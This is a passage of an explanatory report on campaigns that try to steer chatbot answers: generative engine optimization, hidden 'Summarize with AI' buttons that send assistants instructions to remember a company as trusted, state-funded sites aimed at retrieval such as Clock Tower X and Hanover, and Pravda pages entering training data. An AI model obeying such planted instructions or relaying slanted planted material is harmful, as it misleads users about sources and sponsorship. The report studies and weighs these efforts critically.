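Claims about elections and public health go well beyond what these experiments measured. Naaman told Science News that changing the outcome of an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That applies to close elections, and his experiments tested opinions on issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing. Someone's opinion on the death penalty can shift by half a point without changing their vote. A real campaign would also expose voters to the other side's arguments in the weeks before they vote.

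The ratings of Joe Biden in the DiscourseFlip study are even weaker evidence about elections. The paper doesn't say where the 81 students lived, but most of its authors work at Wuhan University in China. If the students were Chinese, many may have held their opinions of Biden less firmly than American voters do, which would make those opinions easier to change.

The Facebook study allows a more careful extrapolation because the researchers knew how many people had seen each link. A drop of 2.28 points across 233 million users means about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. That estimate depends on how often people who change their intentions also change their behaviour, which the headline experiments didn't measure.

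## Attempts to steer AI answers outside the laboratory

Companies and governments already pay people to publish material that AI systems will find and repeat. These efforts are harder to judge than laboratory attacks because outsiders can't compare a commercial system with a copy that lacks the planted material. A full account of a case would show who acted, whether the material was true, whether a system retrieved it and whether the answers changed from a baseline. Public records often show who acted, and journalists have sometimes found a chatbot citing the material, but there is almost no evidence that answers changed.

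### Companies that want AI systems to mention them

Marketers call their version generative engine optimization (GEO). They write and arrange web pages so that AI systems are more likely to use them. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who named the practice, reported in 2024 that changing a page's text could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that such gains came from controlled settings, and says the original study matters as much for making visibility measurable as for the gains it reported.

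A GEO study can show that a page reached the generator and took up space in the answer, but not that the answer favored the page. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) uses the original study's measures, which count the words in sentences that cite a source and weight them by position. Suppose an answer about Orrin's tram has 200 words, and 60 of them are in sentences that cite the tram builder's website. The builder's share of the words is 30% whether those sentences praise the tram or warn that the builder's last project ran over budget.

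*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, found that researchers use "visibility" to mean at least nine different quantities. *From Prompt to Recommendation* reports that four live AI engines cited very few of the same sources for the same prompt, so success on one system may not predict success on another.

Most GEO is ordinary marketing, such as a hotel listing its real prices in a tidy table. Some companies go further and hide prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. When a user clicks the button, it sends an assistant hidden instructions, such as to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The instructions are meant to change the assistant's memory, so a single click could affect later conversations.

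This is closer to the planted commands in Phantom than to a selective-fact attack, because a command is neither true nor false and the assistant doesn't have to retrieve anything. Microsoft counted attempts and identified who made them, but its figures don't show how many assistants followed the commands or whether any recommendation changed.

Paid editing of Wikipedia could affect many AI systems at once, because many corpora contain a copy of it. The practice is much older than chatbots. In 2015, Wikipedia's editors blocked 381 accounts over undisclosed paid editing. Those accounts sold promotion aimed at human readers, so the case is not evidence about AI answers.

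### A contract that named chatbots

Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, works for the Israeli government through the advertising group Havas. It registered in September 2025 under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law that requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to file their contracts. Sludge (2025) put the first contract at $6 million. Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract committed the firm to deploying "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, the contract also used "sentiment movement" among the people reached as a measure of the firm's performance.

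Press reports often value the work at $46.5 million, but this seems to be the total of several agreements. The Examiner describes a later contract worth $9 million. A filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, which, added to the two contracts, total exactly $46.5 million. The filing labels the monthly payments "Digital Advertising" and describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, but does not mention chatbots. The part aimed at AI systems may have cost far less than $46.5 million.

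The firm had set up nine websites by April 2026, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), while the Examiner counted eleven. Each has its own theme. Paxpoint covers peace efforts, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. The strategists built an imitation AI platform to see which pages it would use, much as DiscourseFlip's attacker tests drafts on a stand-in generator. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best.

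The accuracy of the material is largely unknown. Parscale told the Examiner that the sites publish facts and correct false claims by Iran. Some of the content is opinion that fact-checking can't settle, such as an article described by Sludge (2026) that presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights. Other pages make sweeping factual claims. Clock Tower X's *Feeding You Fiction* (2025) states that "the media looks the other way" while Hamas steals aid, tortures and murders, although many news organisations have reported on abuses by Hamas. Calling the campaign a selective-fact attack would require checking its claims one by one, as Yang and colleagues did with their injected documents.

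The evidence conflicts on whether AI systems retrieve the sites. Parscale's team, which as a contractor has a reason to report success, told Axios that popular AI systems were using them but declined to provide data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in wording taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either.

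Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in July. Disinformation experts who had reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data said the campaign was working. According to the summary in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini had been trained on data from the sites, which other chatbots often cited. The two sets of results are compatible, because the outlets used different questions at different times. Training is hard to establish from outside, though, since a chatbot that repeats a site's claim may have retrieved the page or learned the claim elsewhere.

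Even if chatbots often cited Parscale's sites, that wouldn't show that the sites had changed their answers. According to Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026), Drop Site asked one chatbot whether closer military cooperation would benefit the United States. American politicians and think tanks have argued for close military ties with Israel for decades, so a chatbot could easily favour cooperation without Parscale's sites. Only comparing answers with and without the sites would show their effect.

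### The Hanover Institute

A newer Israeli-funded project is much more like the attacks in the laboratory studies. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing on August 6, 2026, and had more than 100 reports online within about a week. Piro, a New York advertising firm, distributes them on behalf of Israel's government advertising agency. The Jerusalem Post found two work orders in Piro's FARA filings, one for $900,000 and one for $100,000, but the filings don't show how much of this went to Hanover.

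Unlike Clock Tower X's contract, the filings don't name AI systems as a target, so the evidence for that aim is indirect. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that the site has a file meant to help language models read it, and that Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". Every headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot. This can help a page rank higher, which is why PoisonedRAG's attacker opened each passage with the target question, but many honest help pages also use questions and answers.

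The reports cite real sources and keep a neutral tone, and their slant lies mostly in framing and emphasis. One report considers whether there is a policy of starvation in Gaza. It notes that several organisations have concluded that there is, and calls this "a count of assertions, not a change in the kind of evidence available". An organisation's conclusion does differ from a court's ruling, but an answer built around that distinction devotes its space to the legal status of the organisations' reports instead of what they found about food.

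Other reports are harder to classify as propaganda. Responsible Statecraft notes one that contradicts Israel's prime minister by saying there is only weak evidence linking foreign funding of universities to antisemitic incidents. Hanover says it presents competing findings where evidence is contested. Nobody seems to have checked a sample of the reports for accuracy, and 404 Media points out that the articles don't link to their sources, which makes checking slower.

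Several news organisations tested whether chatbots cite the Israeli-funded sites.

| Who tested | Sites | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Clock Tower X | Not cited | – | – | – |
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | Not cited | – | Not cited | Not cited |
| Politico | Hanover | Cited | Cited | – | – |
| The Jerusalem Post | Hanover | – | Cited | Not cited | Not cited |
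| Novara Media | Hanover | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | – |

The Politico results come from Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*, and the last row comes from Midlane's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026). Midlane attributes the Politico tests to Piro, which would make them an advertiser's claim, but Politis and The Jerusalem Post both attribute them to Politico.

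ChatGPT and Perplexity each cited Hanover in one test but not in another, so a few questions asked on one day are weak evidence of what most users get. The choice of question also matters. The Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity whether the IDF (the Israeli military) is the most moral army, which is almost word for word the title of a Hanover report. A user who asked more generally about the conduct of the war might never see Hanover's material.

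The tests show that a commercial system can retrieve and rely on a government-funded site within about two weeks of the site's launch. They don't show a change in stance, and Politico warned that its results don't prove that the campaign influenced overall outputs. Some AI companies let developers block chosen websites from a model's searches, so a researcher could get a baseline by asking a few hundred questions with Hanover blocked, then ask them again with it allowed and compare the stance of each pair of answers.

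### How often chatbots repeat Pravda

The Pravda network is a useful contrast because much of its content is false. It is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). False claims make measurement easier because a chatbot that confirms a debunked story is wrong regardless of what it would have answered before.

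Researchers still disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots did so 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put the figure at 5%, based on 416 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. The later study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for grouping answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it.

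Different questions explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Five of the later study's 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and those five produced 160 answers, 32 each. Across all 13 prompts, the chatbots supported a false claim 21 times. Even if all 21 answers came from NewsGuard's prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. The comparison is rough, because NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and companies had several weeks after its report to block Pravda's sites.

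The study also recorded which prompts led chatbots to cite Pravda.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three on false claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |

Based on this pattern, the study attributes the problem to "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources, rather than to deliberate manipulation. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported falsehoods, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Most of the errors therefore had no visible connection to the network.

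But when a chatbot searches the web, manipulation can work through a data void. The study defines "grooming" mainly as getting material into training data, but a retrieval attack has also worked if someone publishes a page on a subject that nobody else covers and a chatbot retrieves it for lack of anything better. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target such voids. Local questions are especially exposed because fewer pages compete to answer them. Perhaps a dozen pages discuss a tram in Orrin, compared with thousands for a question about Gaza.

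Pravda's pages may also reach models through training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 of its English-language pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers train on, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects this to skew future answers on Russian foreign policy. That is possible for obscure topics, but each monthly release of the archive has around two billion items, and developers filter what they take. DFRLab couldn't get a large Llama model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, although the model did complete a false story by the state broadcaster RT almost word for word.

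Whether a site's articles are archived can depend as much on technical accidents as on intent. DFRLab found that a network of pro-China sites was mostly absent from the archive because it loaded its articles with JavaScript, which the archive's crawler doesn't run.

### Where advocacy becomes an attack

Publishing one-sided facts is normal in politics and business, so slant alone can't make something an attack. Four other tests are concealment, coordination, deception about authorship and unauthorised access. Suppose Orrin's council press office publishes ten articles favouring the tram, the tram's builder secretly pays a local columnist to support it, and one wealthy opponent sets up eight websites posing as separate residents' groups.

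| Test | Press office | Hidden sponsor | Fake residents' groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides who is paying | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinates several publications | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Deceives readers about who is speaking | No | Partly | Yes |
| Enters a system without permission | No | No | No |

Unauthorised access is too narrow a test, because all three cases pass it. It applies to a stolen Wikipedia administrator's account, and arguably to Microsoft's hidden instructions, since the user never agreed to the new memory. A test based on coordination is too broad, because the press office would fail it, and so would an honest charity that sends its members a template letter.

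Concealment and deception about authorship are better tests. The columnist is a real person who may believe every word, but readers can't allow for a payment they don't know about. The fake groups are worse for a RAG system because they make one voice look like eight. Repetition can sway language models, so this false independence adds apparent evidence without adding any facts. Neither test is perfect, since a council employee who criticises the tram under a false name also conceals who is writing, perhaps with the good reason that they would otherwise lose their job.

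Clock Tower X and Hanover are hard to classify because they disclose their sponsor. Each of the eleven Clock Tower X sites carries a notice that it operates on behalf of the State of Israel, and Hanover has one at the foot of every page. Hanover also says that it does not claim to be independent or neutral. Parscale cites this openness in denying that he runs a foreign influence campaign. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the Examiner that the wider Israeli effort is "anything but normal lobbying activity". The eleven sites also look like separate organisations at first glance, so they mislead a hurried reader, though perhaps not a careful one, about how many groups are behind them.

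More importantly, the disclosure may never reach the person who reads the AI's answer. When a RAG system divides a page into passages, the notice at the foot can easily be separated from the argument. According to Responsible Statecraft's account of the Drop Site investigation, chatbots cited Parscale's sites without identifying them as part of an influence operation. Most of these sites get a few hundred visitors a month. The publisher has met its duty to those visitors, but the much larger audience for the AI's answers learns nothing about the sponsor. The RAG system's operator could fix this by storing the sponsor's name with every passage from a site and showing it beside the citation.

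### Which rules reach true content

Google's spam policy applies even to true material because it concerns methods, not accuracy. Google defines spam as techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its search systems, and its examples include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google added that wording on May 15, 2026, but PPC Land (2026) notes that the change only clarified existing rules. The policy covers Google's own results, not ChatGPT or Claude. It is unclear where manipulation starts, since all GEO tries to influence generated answers.

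FARA also covers true content, because its definition of political activity includes anything a person believes or intends will influence any section of the American public on US policy or on the interests of a foreign government. FARA requires disclosure but not balance, so a registered agent may publish slanted pages. It doesn't apply to a domestic company or campaign group acting on its own behalf. Clock Tower X and Hanover are among the best-documented cases because their operators filed the required paperwork, but those filings don't show how many others act in secret.

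Wikipedia's written rules go further than either. Its terms of use require paid editors to disclose their employer and client, and its neutrality policy requires articles to represent the significant published views in proportion to their prominence. An editor can therefore remove an accurate passage for giving one side too much weight. Enforcement depends on volunteers noticing violations, and the rules don't protect a RAG system that copied the page before anyone corrected it.

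European Union law puts most of its duties on the companies that run the systems. The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers true statements in principle, but it fits poorly when the manipulator is an outsider who has only published web pages and the chatbot's owner is also a victim. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, but not smaller services, to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from deliberate manipulation of their services. Accurate but slanted pages could contribute to such a risk, though the law lets each platform decide what to do about them.

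AI developers have said less about slanted sources. Anthropic told the Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and works to make them less likely. Google declined to comment, and OpenAI didn't respond. A review for low quality should catch much of Pravda's output, but it may well miss a slanted page that is calm, well organised and has real citations, which is the kind of page that Parscale's team found AI systems most likely to use.
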